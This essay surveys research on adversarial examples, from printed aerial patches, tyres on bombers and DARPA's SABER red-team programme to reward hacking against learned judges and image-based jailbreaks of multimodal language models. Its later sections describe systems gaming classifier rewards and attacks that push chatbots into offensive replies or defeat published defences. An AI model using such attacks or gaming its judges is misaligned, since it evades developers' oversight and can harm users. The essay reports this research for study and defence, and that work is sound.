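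Tests that add a patch to a picture with software leave out many of the conditions that affect a real patch. The most obvious is distance. If each pixel of a satellite picture covers 30 centimetres of ground, a bomber with a 50-metre wingspan is about 167 pixels wide, but a patch 3 metres square takes up only 10 by 10 pixels. Any detail in the pattern smaller than a pixel is lost. The patch must also work in different seasons and at different times of day, and its users cannot choose the angle from which the enemy views it.

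Andrew Du and colleagues, based mainly in Adelaide, tested some of these effects in 2021. They printed patches, placed them on or near parked cars, and took pictures from above. The patches greatly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars, and the researchers took changes in light and weather into account. In 2023 Jiawei Lian and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China objected that a patch on the target usually has little effect on an aerial detector and seldom works on a different one. They left the aircraft uncovered and put the pattern on the ground around it, exploiting the detector's use of the surroundings as evidence. Lu and colleagues had once suggested that this use of the surroundings might make detectors hard to fool.

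These experiments make aerial patches more plausible than the altered stop sign, because an attacker could just knock the sign down, while an air force hiding a bomber needs to keep it intact. But the air force would have to design its patch without access to the enemy's detector, and could seldom check whether the patch had worked. A large printed pattern may also attract the attention of people looking at the same image. It doesn't hide the aircraft from radar, which doesn't record colour.

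### Tyres on Russian bombers

In September 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at the Russian air base at Engels. This is the nearest thing to a battlefield case of an adversarial example, although it involves no calculated pattern. News organisations reported the pictures widely, and there is no serious doubt that the tyres were there. Their purpose is less clear, and there are two main explanations.

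A NATO official told CNN that month that the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft against drones, but did not know whether they would help. Some commentators suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find their target by comparing a camera picture with a stored one. This was plausible, since Ukraine was then adapting its Neptune missile to hit targets on land, but they inferred it from the timing and from what such missiles can do. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the idea some support by saying at a public event that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

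Moore's remark is an official statement about how models behave and doesn't show what Russian commanders intended. Moscow doesn't seem to have explained the tyres publicly, and there seems to be no public record of a missile or drone missing an aircraft because of them.

If the tyres were meant to defeat image matching, they are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but they have little in common with the examples in most of the research described so far. Anyone can see them, and placing them requires no gradient or knowledge of a network's weights. A weapon that compares pictures may not even use a trained classifier. The tyres belong with older camouflage, such as nets, and they fit Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker who is free to make large changes will do so.

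### SABER

DARPA announced its next programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), in March 2025. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, "adversarial AI" attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to AI on the battlefield remains largely unknown. Both GARD and the tyres came before the announcement, so DARPA evidently did not regard either as such a demonstration. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) added that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

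This statement describes the available evidence. It doesn't mean that military systems are safe, because hardly anyone had tested them. Unlike GARD, the programme is to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build and compare defences | Find out how well attacks work |
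| Systems | No military ones | An unmanned ground vehicle and a drone |
| Attacks | Published ones | New ones, combined with older military methods |
| Publication | Expected | Only after review by DARPA |
| Main measure | Accuracy recovered | Loss of speed or of successful missions, with the time and cost of the attack |

The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, wants the red team to combine adversarial examples with physical interference, hacking and electronic warfare, such as jamming radio signals. One of his slides marks eight places to attack in a typical system, from the scenery in front of the sensors to the database that holds the training pictures (Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). For example, the team might hack a camera to alter its pictures, or lay a printed patch on the route.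 Bastian told SIGNAL Media that people who assess these systems had been "overly focused on the model" and should consider everything around it (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough country while its own team tries to make it go faster and the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without a human pilot while the red team tries to make it fail. Neither exercise measures how often a classifier gets a label wrong, which avoids a weakness of the early stop-sign tests, which did not measure what a car would do.

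Bastian scores the red team with the formula

R = 1/(θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. If an attack with T at 0.5 and C at 0.4 slows a vehicle from 10 to 6 metres per second, P is 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.525, and R, its reciprocal, is 1.90. If the team later slows the vehicle to 4 metres per second with the same time and cost, R rises by about 24%, to 2.35. The plan's target is a 20% rise over the first result by the third of four experiments in each exercise, and a 40% rise by the fourth.

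By this measure a crude attack can beat an elegant one. A patch that takes months of computing has to do far more damage than a bucket of mud on the lens to earn the same score. (For the drone, the slides put the mission *failure* rate on top of the fraction, which would lower the red team's score each time it spoiled another mission. Bastian presumably means the success rate under attack.)

DARPA answered questions from would-be bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will try different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. It has to deal with several sensors at once, so a pattern that fools only the camera may not be enough when the vehicle also has lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Each experiment lasts at least a week. DARPA also accepts work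 on attacking "adversarial" drones with AI on board, which seems to mean enemy drones, so a toolkit for testing American systems could also serve as a weapon.

DARPA said that the programme is "not interested" in defence. The red team will share what it learns with the people who built the vehicles, but it is not responsible for making those vehicles harder to fool. The companies and the trade press have described the work differently. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2026) headlined its article *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Kitware (2026), a software company, promises techniques "to protect against" attacks in its announcement, then explains that it leads the development of physical attacks for the programme.

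The contracts came nearly a year after the launch. The official notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. BidPulsar (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists an award of $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin on the same day, and Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The three total about $12.6 million. HigherGov (2026), another tracking site, counts 51 bids.

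BAE's contract runs until the end of January 2028, according to HigherGov. Bastian's plan allows four months for preparation and then nine for each exercise. With a February 2026 start, the ground vehicle exercise would have begun in June and would last until February 2027, and the drone exercise would follow in March. On that schedule, the red team should have finished its first two experiments by the end of August 2026. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results by early October, and outsiders may never see the details, because the exercises require participants to have a secret clearance.

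## Image classifiers as a test case for AI safety, 2016 to 2026

DARPA's red team plays a human enemy, but AI safety researchers have also worried about a fault that can arise without one. Developers often train one AI system by having a second one score its behaviour. The training program then searches for whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that the second system scores highly by mistake. An attacker runs nearly the same search for pictures that an image classifier gets wrong. Researchers can easily measure whether a classifier labels altered pictures correctly. If they can't make it reliable on this task, they have little reason to expect success with systems whose errors are harder to recognise.

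### What the safety papers say

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example and avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought led to needless speculation. One of the five problems was "robustness to distributional shift". For instance, a robot that learned to clean in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

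Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples as part of a different problem, reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designer did not intend, as when a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. Some goals are too abstract for a formula, so designers may need a neural network to calculate the reward, and Amodei and colleagues warned that this network could also have adversarial examples. They suggested adversarial training, combining several rewards, and a reward system that searches for cases where it gives reward wrongly. They added that resistance to adversarial examples would solve only part of the problem, because reward hacking takes other forms too.

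OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow, Papernot and four others, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term". Safety researchers usually asked how to ensure that systems far more intelligent than people would do what their designers intended. The post argued that work could start with simple, existing programs, because they too behave in unintended ways. It cited *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) as evidence beyond image classification. In that paper, Huang, Papernot and colleagues used the image attacks on networks that choose actions. In the video game Pong, a change to the image too faint to notice made a network move its paddle down when it should have gone up.

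The post also invited readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI, so it was partly recruitment. Its example of danger was the altered stop sign. Other safety organisations took up the subject in similar terms. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) reported on new attacks for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and also mentioned self-driving cars. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, later included adversarial examples in a series on key concepts in AI safety.

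In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons to study adversarial robustness. The first was ordinary security, such as keeping malware from getting past a detector. The second was that some networks learn to measure what people want, and other networks may be trained to maximise that measure. A network trained this way, they argued, has an incentive to exploit any errors in the measure, so learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and regular tests for loopholes. They also argued for starting early, because expert review can miss faults that only time reveals. Their example was Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which was accepted for years before anyone found the flaw.

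### Optimising against a judge

The argument about learned rewards depends on four premises.

1. Developers cannot write some goals as formulas, so they train a network to judge whether a system has met them.
2. A training program adjusts the system to raise the judge's score.
3. The judge gives high scores to some inputs that don't deserve them, even if it does well on ordinary tests.
4. The training program can find such inputs, and the resulting behaviour does enough harm to matter.

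Suppose a network classifies camera pictures by whether a robot has plugged in a cable, and it mistakes 1 failure in 10,000 for a success. A developer who checks 1,000 pictures of failures has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake. But if the robot fails 100,000 times during training, the network will classify about ten of those failures as successes. Each earns the same reward as a real success, so training makes the robot more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. If those actions are easier to repeat than the real task, the robot may end up doing little else, and the developer could not foresee this from the network's low average error rate.

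*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, applies this reasoning to several plans for controlling advanced AI. It calls the judge a "helper" and the system under training the "main system". The risk is highest when the main system learns directly from the helper's score, because fooling the helper then raises that score. The risk is lower when the main system learns to imitate people, since there is no score to inflate, or when developers use the helper only to inspect a finished system. But if developers keep adjusting an expensive system until it passes inspection, they bring back some of the pressure to fool the helper. The essay describes these risk ratings as subjective.

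### Robots and picture generators

Roboticists have met this problem with real image classifiers. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a robot can learn to reach situations that fool the classifier into reporting success. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, uses the reward

r(s) = log p(e | s),

where s is the situation the camera sees, e is success at the task, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to success. A probability of 0.01 earns a reward of −4.6, and one of 0.99 earns −0.01. Any situation that fools the classifier into answering 0.99 is therefore worth as much as a finished task.

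*SERL* calls such situations "adversarial" and counters them with a method called VICE. After each round of training, VICE adds every situation the robot has visited to the classifier's training data, labelled as a failure, and retrains the classifier. This mislabels real successes, but the classifier also trains on correctly labelled examples of success. If it trains on equal numbers of visited situations and success examples, its output for a real success should settle no lower than about 0.5, while its output for a situation that merely looked like one should fall towards zero. VICE is close to an earlier proposal by Amodei and colleagues for a reward that responds to attempts to game it. In the 2019 paper, the robot instead occasionally asks a person whether it has succeeded.

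Researchers still use fixed classifiers as rewards. For each task in *PAKT* (2026), the researchers collected about 1,500 pictures of success and 3,000 of failure. They deliberately included failures that look like successes, such as a computer memory module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. After training the classifier on these pictures, they used it as the reward without training it further. The difficult pictures make the classifier less likely to mistake failure for success, but mainly for the kinds of failure the researchers thought of.

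Programs that generate pictures have the same weakness. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators against several learned rewards, some for beauty and others for matching the user's request. With every type of reward, the generators learned to produce unrealistic artefacts that scored highly. Combining rewards, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Adding another reward model, trained on about 200 pictures with and without artefacts, helped.

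*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this partly to the reward model staying the same while the generator keeps learning. A generator of 3D objects, for instance, may give a figure several faces because its reward model scores only flat pictures, each of which looks right on its own. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward model adversarially and reports better-looking pictures with similar benchmark scores, though some bias in the reward models remained.

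Nobody in these experiments set out to fool a classifier, so they support the first three premises better than experiments with altered stop signs do. They also show that training can find the errors. But the harm was a bad picture or a badly inserted part, and a person could see what had gone wrong. The safety argument is mainly about cases in which people can't easily check the result, and serious harm in those cases is still a prediction.

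### Does resistance to small changes carry over?

A photo of a half-inserted memory module differs from a photo of a correctly inserted one by more than a change of 8 levels in each pixel. The 2018 critics of the security argument had already reduced an adversarially trained digit network to 0% accuracy by changing the background, which showed that robustness to small pixel changes need not extend to larger ones. Supporters of the safety argument accept this. Hendrycks and colleagues asked researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplified problem, and FAR.AI called image classification "a poor proxy" for the advanced AI it had in mind.

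Researchers usually defend small changes as a minimum test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to them a necessary condition for robustness but not a sufficient one. A classifier that fails against small changes will also fail when the attacker is allowed larger ones. This argument works well when the attacker is a picture generator, which controls every pixel. It is weaker when the attacker is a robot, which can move objects in front of its camera but can't adjust individual pixels, and may never produce the faint patterns found by attacks limited to small changes.

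Adversarial training offers a more useful parallel. FAR.AI's essay describes networks that were trained against small attacks and then seemed to resist them, although examples made for another network still fooled them. The training had hidden the gradient without removing the errors. The essay compares this to an AI system that learns to satisfy its inspector without becoming safer. The parallel does not depend on the perturbations being small, because it concerns what happens when developers train a system against an imperfect test.

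### Will more capable models solve the problem anyway?

If adversarial examples come from poor understanding, better models might stop being fooled by them without any special effort. FAR.AI says safety researchers have often assumed this, and its main evidence against the assumption comes from the game of Go. Tony Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. Their first opponent won 99% of its games when KataGo did not search ahead, but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions. A later opponent, trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although KataGo is strongly superhuman with about 2,000.

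Go programs are built to beat opponents, so they ought to be hard to exploit. The result shows that even for them, superhuman average play does not guarantee good play in the worst case. It doesn't show that the same holds for systems with broad abilities, which FAR.AI concedes might be more robust.

Research on image classifiers provides evidence for both sides. FAR.AI notes that pretraining on large, general datasets makes image classifiers more robust, and it asked for scaling laws that compare progress in robustness with progress in capability. Bartoldson and colleagues published scaling laws the next year and found that robust accuracy rose with scale, but all their networks used adversarial training. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks still fail on almost every attacked image. So scale has helped, but only in combination with a method that researchers developed specifically for robustness.

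FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before the arrival of AI that transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. By "solve" it meant that nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These were guesses, but they led FAR.AI to be more enthusiastic about control methods that would still work if some of their parts could be fooled, since robustness already had many researchers and had made only modest progress. Someone can therefore accept every premise of the safety argument and still doubt that another defence for image classifiers is the best use of a researcher's time.

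### Pictures as a way into language models

By 2023, some chatbots could process images, and developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested whether this training held up on worst-case inputs. The researchers were mostly unconcerned with practical attackers. They noted that some safety researchers regard misaligned AI as a threat to human existence, in which case even one failure could be devastating.

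The researchers began with text, using two published search methods that could insert up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid offensive language, the better method succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases and the other in at most 1%. To test the methods themselves, the researchers built problems for an older model, GPT-2, and kept to those that a brute-force search had already solved. The better method solved only 11.1% of these, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its low success rate against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Attacks on image defences had also often failed because the attacks were poor.

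Images were much easier to attack than text. The researchers started from random noise and used projected gradient descent, the standard image attack, to change the pixels until the model began its reply with a chosen offensive phrase. This worked every time on all four models they tried. Pixel values can change in small steps, so the gradient is a good guide to which changes will work. A program searching for a text attack has to swap whole tokens, because words can't be changed in small steps.

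These were small open models, the attack required full knowledge of their weights, and the test for offensive language was a simple word list. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too, and Andy Zou and colleagues published one the following month. Pictures still worked better than text in at least some later tests. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* that one picture could work with many requests and on several models, and that it succeeded more often than text-only methods.

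Researchers also carried defences over from image classifiers to language models. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes adversarial training and randomised smoothing among the earlier work that the newer field builds on. But developers of language models often do adversarial training with attacks that have already succeeded, instead of searching for the worst allowed input at every step. This gives less protection against new attacks.

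Researchers working on language models were slower to adopt the rule about adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of their defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many developers had tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, and Nasr and colleagues call this "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

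People are still often better than programs at finding errors in language models. Researchers had expected the opposite, because a gradient program that needs little computation finds errors in image classifiers better than any person. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. A thorough test of a language model may therefore need human attackers, which would make it slower and more expensive than a test of an image classifier.

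### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that the field has moved from a problem it could not solve to problems that are harder in almost every respect. Two of the group, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defences.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | A wrong label | Text that someone judges harmful |
| What the attacker may do | Change pixels within a budget | Write anything, and sometimes retrain the model |
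| Search for attacks | Follow the gradient | Often human trial and error |
| Basis for a defence | Training or proof for a stated set of changes | Training on known attacks, filters and other ad hoc methods |
| Score | Accuracy on labelled pictures | Often the opinion of another language model |
| Repeating a test | Same network, same data | Companies may change the system without notice |

An attack on an image classifier needs a budget, meaning a limit on how much the image can change, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. Attacks that get dangerous instructions from a language model have no such budget, because the instructions are unwanted whatever the user typed, and so there is no original input from which to measure a distance. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes wouldn't count as an attack either, since anyone can do it. But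 retraining a language model may remove its safeguards and leave dangerous knowledge in place, so some researchers now try to build models that resist retraining.

Scoring defences creates a problem similar to reward hacking. If a defence filters a chatbot's answers with a network similar to the one that judges the test, both networks will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. A judge may also count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even one that is useless to an attacker.

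Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. Some researchers welcome the difficulty because it comes from working on real threats instead of toy problems. Others think the new task is simpler, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that people can break a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, so it is hard even to define what the model must avoid. Companies also protect users by combining several safeguards, but the more complicated and secret the whole system is, the harder it is for outsiders to test.

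The most serious objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Any added difficulty helps a company that wants to discourage casual misuse, but it is less help to a developer who uses a model as a judge in training, because the training program can keep searching for ways to fool the judge until training ends.

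Work from 2026 mostly supports the complaint about evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) states in its subtitle that language-model judges fail to measure adversarial robustness reliably. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes an evaluation that takes computing power into account. Stating an amount of computing power could help researchers compare defences on the same terms, as the perturbation budget did for pictures. Rando and colleagues have become more pessimistic. In 2025 they wrote in their title that the problems were getting harder to solve and evaluate, and in the version for a 2026 conference they write that the field "is not making any progress" on language models.

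They are almost as critical of the image work. They write that even the problem of making classifiers resist small changes to an image remains largely unsolved, and that researchers still do not fully understand why classifiers have this weakness. They value the problem because it was precise enough for people to compare methods and discover when a claim was false. They want each paper to state whether its purpose is to expose a real security risk or to improve scientific understanding. For the scientific work, they recommend similarly narrow problems, and warn that researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope of securing language models in general.
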